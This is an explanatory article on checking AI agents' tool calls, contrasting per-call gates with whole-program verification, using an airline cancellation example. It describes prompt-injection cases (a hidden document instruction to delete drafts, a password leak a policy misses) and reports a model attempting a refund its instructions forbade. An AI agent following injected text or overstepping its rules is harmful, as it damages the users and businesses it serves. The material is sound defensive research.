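# Checking an AI agent's whole action program before it runs, or each tool call as it is issued

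## What is the difference between checking calls one by one and checking a whole program?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software functions, or tools, that let it take actions such as looking up a record, sending an email or moving money. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a request, known as a *tool call*, that names one function and supplies the arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function and returns the result. An airline's customer service agent might issue one tool call to fetch a reservation and another to cancel it, and the cancellation may be hard to undo.

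Most agents work in a loop. The model reads the user's request, issues a tool call, and uses the result to choose the next call, repeating this until the task seems finished. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes this as alternating between planning and execution, where the order of steps depends on the user's words, the descriptions of the installed apps and the results of earlier steps. The loop lets an agent cope with surprises, but it also means that nobody knows the full list of actions until the last one is over.

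Some of the resulting failures are plain mistakes. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation without first checking that the passenger is eligible. The cancellation succeeds because the airline's cancellation function does not enforce the airline's rules. Other failures are attacks. In a *prompt injection*, somebody plants text in data the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, thought it unlikely that a general-purpose agent could offer reliable guarantees against such attacks while both the agent and its defences relied on the language models of the day. This doubt is the main reason to put the check in conventional software outside the model.

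A *per-call gate* inspects each tool call just before it runs, and allows or blocks it. Alternatively, the agent can first write a *plan program*, which is a complete set of tool calls with their order, their branches and the links that carry data from one call to the next. A checker then analyses the whole program before any of it runs.

### Traces, policies and contracts

Both kinds of check need something precise to be about. He and colleagues use the *trace*, which is the sequence of tool calls in one run. A trace of k calls looks like this:

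σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

Here aᵢ is the tool, xᵢ the arguments and rᵢ the result of the i-th call. A *policy* is a rule that separates the allowed traces, or sets of traces, from the forbidden ones. Take the airline rule that an agent must confirm that no flight has departed before it cancels a reservation. As a condition on traces it becomes:

for every cancellation call c there is a flown-status call c′ such that c′ ≺ c, c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = true

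The sign ≺ means "happens before", and a result of true means the passenger has flown no part of the trip. The formula is stricter than the English sentence because it requires the check to be on the same reservation and to return true.

A *tool contract* is narrower than a policy, which can connect calls made far apart in a run. The contract covers a single call to one tool and specifies what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee that the call returns a confirmation number.

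A policy covers only the events that its author thought to include. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine an email agent under a rule about which senders it may answer. The agent reads a message, leaks a password, and then sends a reply that the rule allows. A checker for that rule finds nothing wrong because the rule doesn't cover leaks. Checking each call and checking the whole program both have this weakness, so it is no reason to prefer either.

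### Cancelling reservation RES123

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123 and refund it. Under a simplified form of the policy He and colleagues use, the agent may cancel only if the booking is no more than 24 hours old and the agent has checked that no flight on the reservation has been flown. Their specifications also require the refund amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, so that the model cannot make up a figure.

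An agent in the ordinary loop might produce these calls, one at a time:

1. `get_reservation("RES123")` returns the record, with the time of booking and the price.
2. `no_flights_flown("RES123")` returns true.
3. `hours_between(booking_time, now)` returns 12.
4. `cancel_reservation("RES123")` returns a confirmation.
5. `refund("RES123", price)` returns a confirmation.

When the model issues call 4, call 5 does not exist yet, so the gate can use only the three finished calls and the proposed cancellation. It can find the flown-status check, which returned true, and the 12 hours in the trace, and allow the cancellation. If the model had gone straight from call 1 to the cancellation, the gate would have found no flown-status check and blocked it. The model could then run the missing check and try again.

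The same task as a plan program needs one branch:

```
resv  = get_reservation("RES123")
clear = no_flights_flown("RES123")
hours = hours_between(resv.booking_time, now)

if clear and hours <= 24:
    cancel_reservation("RES123")
    refund("RES123", resv.price)
else:
    explain_refusal()
```

The condition after `if` is a *guard*, which uses data to decide which branch a run takes. The program hasn't queried the airline's database yet, so the checker can't tell whether the booking is 12 hours old or 26. It can still confirm that both rules hold whatever the database contains, because the program has only two paths. One path cancels the reservation only after checking its flown status, and the guard ensures that the check returned true and that at most 24 hours have passed since booking. The other path doesn't cancel the reservation.

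If the second line were deleted and the guard shortened to `hours <= 24`, the program would look up the booking, check its age and cancel it without checking whether the passenger had flown. He and colleagues use a faulty plan of this sort as their own example. An analyser checks the whole program, so it can reject this one before the first lookup. A per-call gate would let the lookup and the age calculation run, then stop the cancellation. If the booking were 26 hours old, the gate would miss the fault, because it checks only the calls made in a given run and that run would not reach the cancellation.

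### What soundness promises

*Static analysis* means reasoning about a program's possible runs without running it. Compilers do this when they reject code that would add a number to a date. Here, *whole-program analysis* means static analysis of a plan program.

A check is *sound* if, given its assumptions, it never accepts anything that breaks the policy. A sound gate blocks any call that would turn the trace so far into a forbidden one, and a sound whole-program analysis rejects any program with at least one possible run that would break the policy. Both guarantees depend on the assumptions being true. If `no_flights_flown` sometimes returns true for a passenger who is already in the air, a sound check of either kind will approve a cancellation that the airline never meant to allow.

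A sound check may still reject plans that would have done no harm, and for program analysis this is close to unavoidable. To avoid it, the analyser would need the exact set of runs that a program can have, which no algorithm can always compute for programs in a general-purpose language. The analyser therefore uses *over-approximation*: it works with a larger set that is certain to contain every real run and probably contains some that could never happen. Barke and Murali propose over-approximating the states that an agent may reach, and flagging any path on which a high-impact action such as a refund becomes available before the evidence for it. A warning means only that the analyser could not rule out a run that goes wrong.

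The airline program can show how a false alarm arises. Suppose it had an extra branch: if the reservation's status is "test booking", cancel at once and skip the flown-status check. Suppose too that the lookup function never returns that status for a real customer. Then no run of the program breaks the policy. But unless the lookup's contract records this fact, the analyser has to treat the branch as live, and it rejects the program. A gate has no such trouble, since the actual status was "confirmed" and the branch stayed untaken. Somebody can repair the false alarm by adding the missing fact to the contract, or by deleting the useless branch. What a designer cannot do is tune the alarms away by guesswork and still call the check sound. (A checker that rejected every program would be perfectly sound, and no use to anybody.)

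### Where plan-first agents came from

Writing the plan before acting began as a way to complete more tasks, not as a safety measure. He et al. cite *Plan-and-Solve*, a 2023 prompting method, and *Plan-and-Act*, from 2025, which separate planning from execution but don't verify the plan. For security, the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 splitting an agent into two models: a privileged model that plans and calls tools, and a *quarantined model* that reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. In 2024 the paper behind AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, described an agent that commits to the tools it needs for a task and loses access to all others. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* brought these ideas together in June 2025 in a set of six patterns. In its plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes a list of calls before it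 reads any outside data. Beurer-Kellner et al. give the example of an assistant that must send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can still alter the body of the email. Their code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program that can call tools and pass untrusted text to quarantined models.

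### When the agent commits, and when the check happens

Having an agent plan first is different from having somebody check the plan first, and systems exist that do either without the other. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. A check afterwards can discover a wrongful cancellation but cannot prevent it. The survey's taxonomy also needs a level for when the agent commits to its actions, because this varies independently of when the check happens.

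At one extreme, the agent chooses its actions one call at a time and an ordinary gate checks each call, so there is never a whole plan to inspect. Barke and Murali sketch such a gate for a shop. The agent looks up an order, reads the return policy and then tries to issue a refund. The gate blocks the refund because the customer has not yet sent the goods back, so the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

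CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the program before the run starts but checks it one call at a time during the run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a privileged model that writes the plan from the user's prompt and a quarantined model that handles untrusted content. Each piece of data carries a *label*, which records such things as where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call executes, it must pass a policy check that uses the call's actual values.

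ACE, designed by Li and colleagues, also writes the program first, using only the user's query. Before anything runs, it checks the program for forbidden data flows and rejects it if it finds any.

The remaining combination is static analysis for an agent with no overall plan. One example is TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on the programming language Scala 3 and describe in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. The agent works turn by turn in the usual loop, but at each turn it submits a snippet of code instead of a bare tool call. The Scala compiler checks the whole snippet, which runs only if it compiles. The code for the next turn is not yet determined.

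| | Policy checked on each call during the run | Policy checked on code before that code runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses its actions as it goes** | Ordinary per-call gates | TACIT, one snippet at a time |
| **Agent fixes a whole program first** | CaMeL | ACE |

The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. A TACIT snippet with a single call is close to a gated call, and a snippet that performs the entire task is close to a plan program. SOTERIA verifies a plan before the run and also checks each call during it, so it belongs in more than one cell and was left out of them all.

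Early commitment and early checking address different problems. Early commitment protects the agent's course of action from whatever it reads later, even without a policy, but it does not improve the program itself. The faulty cancellation plan above was complete before the run began and no attacker had touched it, yet it would have broken the airline's rule on every booking less than a day old. Early checking catches that fault, but it does not stop the agent from changing course. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that, in TACIT, a malicious document can still influence what the agent tries to do next. TACIT's protection is that the compiler must also accept any code the agent writes in response.

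## What can a gate decide when it sees one call at a time?

In computer security, a checkpoint between a program and whatever the program could damage is called a *reference monitor*. A per-call gate qualifies as one if every tool call has to pass through it and the agent cannot alter it. It should also be small enough to verify. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *NOMOS* that checking every access and keeping the mechanism simple are principles older than AI agents. These requirements come before any choice of rules, because an agent with a second route into the airline's database, or with permission to edit the file of rules, can cancel reservations whatever the rules are.

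Builders put the gate in different places. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds it to LangChain, a widely used framework for writing agents, where it intercepts the function that runs each step of the agent's loop. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway outside the agent, which intercepts traffic between the agent and its model and between the agent and its tools. The gateway removes any call it refuses from the model's reply before the agent receives it. A gateway is harder for an agent to tamper with than code in the agent's own process. However, Google's does not evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. A company that wants every call checked would have to turn streaming off.

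A gate's information also limits what it can decide. The gate may have only the proposed call, or the trace so far as well, or a language model's opinion of what the user wanted.

### Checking the arguments alone

The simplest gates match each call against fixed conditions. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a specification for such gates, each rule pairs a condition, made up of a field, an operator and a value, with an action: allow, deny, audit or block. Such conditions are enough to enforce a spending cap or a list of banned commands. Preconditions in tool contracts are often checks of this kind.

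Help Net Security's *Prismor* describes an open-source gate that compares a coding agent's calls with a set of patterns and returns allow, warn or block. The gate's developer, PrismorSec, rates a preset for feature work on unfamiliar code at 31 percent coverage and 9 percent friction, and one that cuts off the network and the command line at 100 percent coverage and 90 percent friction. These are the vendor's own scores, but they are consistent with a real limit of checking one call at a time. The call `cancel_reservation("RES123")` is the same text whether or not the agent has checked the passenger's flown status, so a gate with only that text must allow the call in both cases or block it in both.

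AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang and colleagues designed, starts from single calls but can use more. Its rules have three working parts, as in this one for a bank's agent:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here a transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a *predicate*, a function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate in a rule comes out true, the gate applies the enforcement, which here pauses the agent until the user approves the transfer.

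A predicate can read the user's request and the agent's past steps as well as the current call. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The last step is only "pour", so the gate has to get the target from the earlier steps. It stops the robot because laptops are not on the list of things that may get wet.

Wang and colleagues' tests on a coding agent show a different complication, since one tool call can contain a whole program. The agent submits Python code as a single argument, and the predicates search it for warning signs, such as a request to an unlisted website together with a command that prints the response. The researchers concede that tracing the data through the code would be more accurate.

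### Checking the call against the trace

A gate that keeps the trace can enforce rules about order. He and colleagues run such a gate, the SpecMonitor, before every tool call in SOTERIA. The method is short:

```
check(trace, call):
    if call.arguments break the tool's precondition:
        return BLOCK
    candidate = trace + call
    for each rule in the policy:
        if candidate breaks the rule:
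            return BLOCK, rule
    return ALLOW
```

The proposed call has no result yet, so the rules can use its name and arguments but not its outcome. After the tool runs, the SpecMonitor checks the result against the postcondition in the tool's contract. If the result violates the postcondition, the SpecMonitor aborts the run, because the contract is wrong about the tool and anything proved from it is unreliable.

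When the agent proposes to cancel reservation RES123, the gate adds the cancellation to the end of the trace and tests both airline rules on the result. The same call gets a different verdict depending on what came before it:

| Finished calls when the agent proposes to cancel RES123 | Flown-status rule | 24-hour rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup; age is 12 hours | Broken: no check in the trace | Holds | Block |
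| Lookup; age is 12 hours; flown-status check on RES123 returned true | Holds | Holds | Allow |
| Lookup; age is 12 hours; flown-status check on RES132 returned true | Broken: wrong reservation | Holds | Block |

The check is only as reliable as the facts in the trace. Yu and colleagues limit their gate's store of facts to fields from real tool results and the user's own messages, excluding anything the agent says. If a malicious document leads the model to claim that "the user has approved this transfer", the store still contains no approval, and the gate blocks the transfer.

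Sometimes a gate needs a fact that is in a company's database and not in the trace. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a shop's agent with a customer who demanded a refund to his PayPal account, although he had paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. Their system, Agent-C, queries the shop's records before the call runs and compares the two payment methods. The query only reads data, and the approach assumes that no other process changes the records in the meantime.

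### Rules about what must happen later

Agent-C also has a language for rules about time. *Before* requires that one call precede another, and *After* requires that one call eventually follow another. *Seq* requires that a certain pair of calls occur in order, *Exists* requires that a certain call occur at some point, and *Forall* puts a condition on every call to a tool. In this notation the airline's flown-status rule would look roughly like this:

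```
Before(cancel_reservation(id = r), True,
       f: no_flights_flown(id = s),
       r == s && output(f) == true)
```

Rules with *After* don't fit the simple history check. For example, a rule might say that an agent that opens a file must later close it. Just after the agent opens the file, the trace contains an opening and no closing, but the agent has done nothing wrong yet. A gate that blocked every trace that didn't yet satisfy the rule would stop agents from opening files at all.

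Kamath and colleagues therefore test whether the trace could still turn out well. Write τ for the trace with the proposed call added, and Ψ for the complete set of rules. Agent-C allows the call if

⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable

which means that at least one finished trace begins with τ and obeys every rule in Ψ. The system passes this formula to Z3, an *SMT solver*, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Requiring every possible continuation to obey the rules would be far too strict, since an agent could misbehave later after almost any call.

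The Agent-C paper proves that this check is sound. If the trace was compliant before Agent-C released a call, it is still compliant with the call added. But "compliant" here means only that a lawful ending is still possible. If the model stops while the file is still open, Agent-C cannot make it close the file and ends the run with an error marker. The guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end without that marker.

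In tests with simulated airline customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 70 percent of tasks without a gate, and GPT-5 in about 71 percent. With Agent-C, both reached 100 percent. This is good evidence that the enforcement works as designed, but weaker evidence that the airline would be satisfied, because the score measures conformance to the encoded rules.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

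Most companies write their policies in prose, which somebody has to turn into rules. Language models can do some of this work. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. The rules had a precision of about 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, so few of the actions they stopped were harmless, but they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous ones.

NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, also has a language model extract the rules, and then checks them with ordinary software before any agent runs under them. Each rule is a tuple:

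r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The clause is the policy sentence that the rule enforces, and the tools are the functions the rule covers. A rule is either a *forbidden* rule, which blocks a call while its predicate is true, or a *precondition* rule, which blocks a call until its predicate becomes true. If a fact is missing, a precondition rule blocks the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through. NOMOS therefore prefers precondition rules for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

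NOMOS has a language model read the policy five times to produce candidate rules. A deterministic pass then compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and NOMOS keeps the candidates that a majority of the readings support. Yu and colleagues call the deterministic pass static verification, but it checks only the rule file and never examines a plan program. An agent under the finished gate still chooses its calls one at a time.

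The pass repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No customer lookups until the agent has identified the customer | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading data | The user must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
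| No available tool can satisfy the rule | Authentication required where no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and NOMOS cannot narrow it | A compensation rule on all tools | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues repeated the process on a separate set of candidates with all the checks switched off. NOMOS then produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3, respectively, could never work. One of the retail rules would have stopped every conversation because it blocked the only two tools that could identify the customer.

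A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. For a telephone company, the compiler turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The tools and arguments all match, but the rule does the reverse of what the company wanted. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

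Replay did not catch every error. One airline clause forbids changes to basic economy flights, and NOMOS attached it to the tool that updates reservations. The same tool changes the cabin, which the policy allows for these tickets, so the gate blocked some legitimate upgrades.

Yu and colleagues tested the finished gate against a separate, handwritten set of rules, which is more informative than scoring a gate by its own rules. Without the gate, 66.3 percent of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke a handwritten rule; with it, 2.6 percent did. The retail rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline improvement is smaller if the clause about customer confirmation is read as letting a single "yes" cover several changes announced together, because the rate without a gate is then 36.8 percent. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler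 had produced no rule.

### Asking a language model to judge the call

Some requirements are hard to write as conditions on a trace. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking the customer to confirm it. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their handwritten rules because software cannot easily tell whether a message lists the details. The user's intent is even harder to write as a condition, because nobody can list in advance every call that would surprise a customer.

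A gate can pass such questions to a second language model. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, work this way. An administrator writes constraints in ordinary English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. For each proposed call, the second model receives the user's prompt, the conversation history, the constraints and the list of available tools. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it obeys the constraints. The call runs only if it passes both checks, though an administrator can turn off the first.

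Help Net Security recounts Google's example of an agent that handles documents and email for a finance team and also has a tool for deleting drafts. The administrator has written a single constraint, which stops the agent from emailing quarterly figures to anyone outside the company before their release. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. Then the agent opens a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. No constraint covers deletion, so a gate with only the email rule would have allowed the call. The intent check stops it because the user did not ask for the deletion.

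With an LLM as the judge, the gate no longer gives a guarantee. "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary," says Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google. She recommends reviewing the verdicts in a dry run before letting them block anything, and using the policies alongside other controls. She also advises putting any fact that a policy depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions, where the judge can read it.

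A judge can also get plain facts wrong. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 calls that their handwritten rules had already classified, and the two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the conversation record showed that the model had made a factual mistake. It ruled four bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation window when they were 23 hours old. In seven cases it refused a cabin change because nobody had verified whether any flights had been flown, though all of them were in the future. The rules had missed three real violations, and most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation clause. The sample deliberately included many violations, so none of these figures is an error rate, and newer models may well do better. Still, the cancellation and cabin-change mistakes were in subtraction and comparing dates, which ordinary code does reliably.

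A judge that reads the conversation may also be reading an attacker's text, so the doubt Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raised about defences built on language models applies to the judge as well as the agent. It seems sensible to give a judge only the questions that fixed rules cannot settle. Prismor has an optional mode like this, where a quick check handles the clear cases and a language model handles the rest.

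### What happens after a block

A blocked agent usually gets an explanation. NOMOS returns a tool error with the rule's identifier and the policy sentence the rule is based on, so that the model can try something else. Google's engine replaces the model's reply with a denial message and a reason that the agent can pass on to the user. AgentSpec lets a rule's author choose whether to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke so that it can plan a correction.

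Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still generating the call. With an open model, it discards the forbidden call and has the model generate another from the same point. It can't access the internals of a commercial model, so there it has to send the whole prompt again. If several attempts fail, it gives the model an error message with the likely reasons.

In NOMOS, a customer's confirmation covers one attempt to change data. If the attempt fails, the agent must ask the customer again before it retries, even if it has corrected the call's arguments.

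In the airline example, the explanation is enough because the model can run the missing flown-status check and continue. But He and colleagues warn that by the time a gate blocks an agent, its earlier actions may already have put it in a state from which it cannot recover. Dantas and colleagues found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead.

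Yu and colleagues found such a case in their retail tests. The shop allowed only one modification per order, but some customers wanted to change both the items and the delivery address. An agent that changed the items first could no longer change the address. The gate correctly allowed the item change, which was within the rules when the agent proposed it. The later address change was not, and no error message could make it possible again. Agents without the gate also lost the address change, so the gate neither caused nor prevented the problem.

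Rules can also conflict with each other. NOMOS checks that no rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy that same rule, but it does not check pairs of rules. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules, one of which blocked the tool that the other depended on. Each rule passed every check, and the gate loaded the file without flagging the conflict. An agent could obey both rules and never finish the task.

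Agent-C's solver looks further ahead than a plain history check, but it checks only whether the run can still end without breaking the policy, not whether it can still complete the task. If the policy contains only prohibitions and *Before* rules, stopping at once is always allowed, so the solver doesn't detect when a task becomes impossible. It could have caught the problem with the retail order if somebody had encoded the limit on modifications and a requirement that both changes take place. A rule writer can find the limit in the shop's policy, but the two changes came from one customer's request, and nobody had written a rule about them.

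## How does a verifier check every path through a plan before it starts?

The retailer's gate could not protect the address change because it checked each call only when the agent proposed it. A verifier that works before the run has a different difficulty, because the plan might produce a different trace for every record in the company's database. The verifier can't try them all, so it uses logical formulas that each describe many runs at once. This works only if the language for writing plans is simple enough.

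### Why the plan language has to be limited

No checker can be perfect if an agent writes its plan in ordinary Python. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. This result, now called *Rice's theorem*, holds unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs have the property "never cancels a reservation without a flown-status check" and others don't, so the theorem applies to it.

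Lecture slides from Brown University prove the theorem from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this for every program. The proof carries over to the airline. Take any program F that calls no tools, and put a cancellation after it:

```
run F
cancel_reservation("RES123")
```

This plan breaks the flown-status rule if F stops, and obeys it if F runs forever. A perfect checker for the rule would therefore determine whether F stops. No algorithm can do that for every F, so no perfect checker exists.

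Course notes from the University of Oregon describe the result as a choice of two from three properties: an analysis can be automatic, always finish, or give exact answers. Verifiers for plans usually give up exactness, which causes the false alarms described earlier, so that they can cover every run. By contrast, testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, as Møller and Schwartzbach (2020) point out in *Static Program Analysis*.

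A designer can also restrict the language planners write in. Without loops or recursion, every F stops and the argument above no longer applies. The verifier still needs a time limit, because some formulas may take too long to settle. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that did five things at once: be sound, accept every safe plan, scale to large problems, keep the meaning of the original requirements, and leave the agent able to complete its tasks.

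### The precedent in the Linux kernel

Linux's *eBPF* system (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets users load their own programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine, so each program must first pass through a verifier, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains.

The verifier first checks the program's layout and rejects the program if any of its instructions are unreachable. It then follows the possible paths from the first instruction and simulates each step, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page. It doesn't have the real values, so it tracks the type and possible range of the value in each register (a storage slot in the processor). If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier gives the number a minimum of 9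 on the branch where the test passes and a maximum of 8 on the other. It also rejects a program that reads a register before anything has written to it.

The verifier also stops after exploring one million instructions, and refuses the program if it hasn't finished by then. It rejects some safe programs, and the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* offers no way to find out whether a program will pass except to try loading it.

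The kernel's verifier applies the same requirements to every program, which must use memory safely and terminate. Rules for agents, such as an airline's cancellation rules, vary between organizations. A verifier for agents therefore needs two extra inputs that somebody has to write, the policy and the tool contracts.

### SOTERIA's plans

SOTERIA's planner is a language model that must write its plans in a small, purpose-built language. (ACE restricts its plans too.) He and colleagues treat each plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph of *states* joined by *transitions*. A state is a stage of the procedure. A transition makes at most one tool call, may update some variables, and moves the run to another state. Where several transitions leave a state, guards determine which one the run takes. Every plan ends in an accepting state if the task is complete or a halting state if the agent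 cannot safely continue.

Their faulty cancellation plan looks like this, with slightly simplified notation and the tool names used earlier:

```
plan cancel(rid, reason, now):

LOOKUP:        resv = get_reservation(rid)
               goto CHECK_AGE

CHECK_AGE:     hours = hours_between(resv.booking_time, now)
               goto CHECK_RULES

CHECK_RULES:   if hours <= 24: goto DO_CANCEL
               else:           goto NOT_PERMITTED

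DO_CANCEL:     result = cancel_reservation(rid, reason)
               goto DONE

accepting: DONE
halting:   NOT_PERMITTED
```

The plan enforces the 24-hour rule but never calls `no_flights_flown`.

Some steps need judgement, such as choosing suitable flights for a family. A plan can give such a step to a language model and attach a condition that the answer must meet, for example that it includes at least one flight and that every flight chosen has enough seats. The verifier allows for any answer that meets the condition, and SOTERIA tests the actual answer against the condition during the run.

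### Carrying facts from state to state

For each state s, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have when a run arrives there. He and colleagues call this the *symbolic state*. At the start it contains only the plan's own precondition, which here is that `rid` is a valid reservation number. Each transition from s to the next state s′ then adds to it:

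Σ(s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

The letter g stands for the transition's guard, and δ adds whatever the transition's action establishes. An assignment adds the fact that the variable equals the assigned expression. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, because the verifier relies only on the tool's contract and never runs the tool. If the lookup's contract guaranteed a record but set no conditions on its contents, the verifier would have to allow for a price of minus $300.

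For the faulty plan the formulas build up as follows:

| State | What holds when a run arrives |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `rid` is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | The above, and `resv` meets the lookup's postcondition |
| CHECK_RULES | The above, and `hours` meets the postcondition of `hours_between` |
| DO_CANCEL | The above, and `hours` ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | Everything at CHECK_RULES, and `hours` > 24 |
| DONE | Everything at DO_CANCEL, and `result` meets the cancellation's postcondition |

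The row for DO_CANCEL covers bookings of any permitted age, such as one hour or 12 hours, so the verifier does not need to list them.

### The proof obligations

A *proof obligation* is a statement that the verifier must prove before it accepts the plan. SOTERIA has one for each tool call:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(arguments)

P is the tool's precondition. The formula requires that every set of values with which a run could make the call satisfies P.

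Next come two obligations about progress. Every state before the end must be reachable, so its Σ(s) must be satisfiable. Where guards leave a state, at least one must be true whatever the values are:

Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The faulty plan passes this check because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written one branch for `hours < 24` and another for `hours > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither branch, and SOTERIA would reject the plan.

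Reachability also matters for the "test booking" branch described earlier, which cancelled at once for a status that no real customer has. If the lookup's contract ruled out this status and the branch led to its own cancellation state, SOTERIA would reject the plan for containing a dead branch, and the planner would have to delete the branch.

To check the policy obligations, the verifier needs more than the values of variables. The flown-status rule is about the order of calls, and the variables do not record when a call took place. The verifier therefore adds a *ghost state*, which exists only in the proof. It has a counter that goes up by one with each action, and a log for every tool the policy mentions. Each log entry contains the step number, the arguments and the result. The ghost state also has a *provenance map*, which records the tools whose results went into each variable.

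At every accepting and halting state, the verifier must prove that the finished log obeys the policy. In code, the flown-status rule becomes:

```
for every entry c in log_cancel
  there is an entry f in log_flown such that
    f.step   <  c.step   and
    f.rid    == c.rid    and
    f.result == true
```

Because the verifier tests each path at its end, it can also check rules about what must happen later. For example, He et al. have a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. At the final state, the verifier can check whether the log contains that read after the write.

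The verifier uses the provenance map to check rules such as one requiring a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. After `amount = resv.price`, the map lists `get_reservation` as a source of `amount`. After `amount = 500`, it lists no source, and a refund of that amount fails the check. The map records only which tool supplied the data, not which call. Under this encoding, a plan that looked up RES123 and RES456 could refund RES123 at the price of RES456, because the log would contain a lookup of RES123 and the amount would come from a lookup, though of RES456. A rule that the refund must equal the price in the record for RES123 would prevent this. The 24 airline rules in the SOTERIA experiments state their data dependencies as comparisons of this kind.

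### Finding and repairing the missing check

SOTERIA sends all the obligations to Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier uses Z3, the solver inside Agent-C. To prove that A implies B, Z3 searches for values that make A true and B false. If it can show that none exist, the implication holds for every possible run.

The faulty plan can end in two ways. If it ends at NOT_PERMITTED, it has cancelled nothing, so the cancellation log is empty and the rule holds automatically. If it ends at DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log has none. The proof then fails because the rule requires a matching entry in the flown-status log. Tool contracts could not have revealed this fault, because each contract covers one call and the fault is that another call is missing.

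Dafny reports an error at the failed assertion. SOTERIA rejects the plan and gives the planner a diagnostic that identifies the violated rule and advice from a template for that kind of mistake. The planner can try again up to eight times.

The repair must add the missing call to `no_flights_flown` and a guard that lets the plan cancel only if the call returns true. With the call alone, the plan would still cancel when the result was false, and the proof would now fail on the last line of the rule.

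He and colleagues show the corrected plan only through one of its runs, which goes from LOOKUP to a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, and then through the original states to DONE. A plan that fits that run and passes the check would be:

```
LOOKUP:        resv = get_reservation(rid)
               goto CHECK_FLOWN

CHECK_FLOWN:   clear = no_flights_flown(rid)
               goto CHECK_AGE

CHECK_AGE:     hours = hours_between(resv.booking_time, now)
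               goto CHECK_RULES

CHECK_RULES:   if clear and hours <= 24: goto DO_CANCEL
               else:                     goto NOT_PERMITTED

DO_CANCEL:     result = cancel_reservation(rid, reason)
               goto DONE
```

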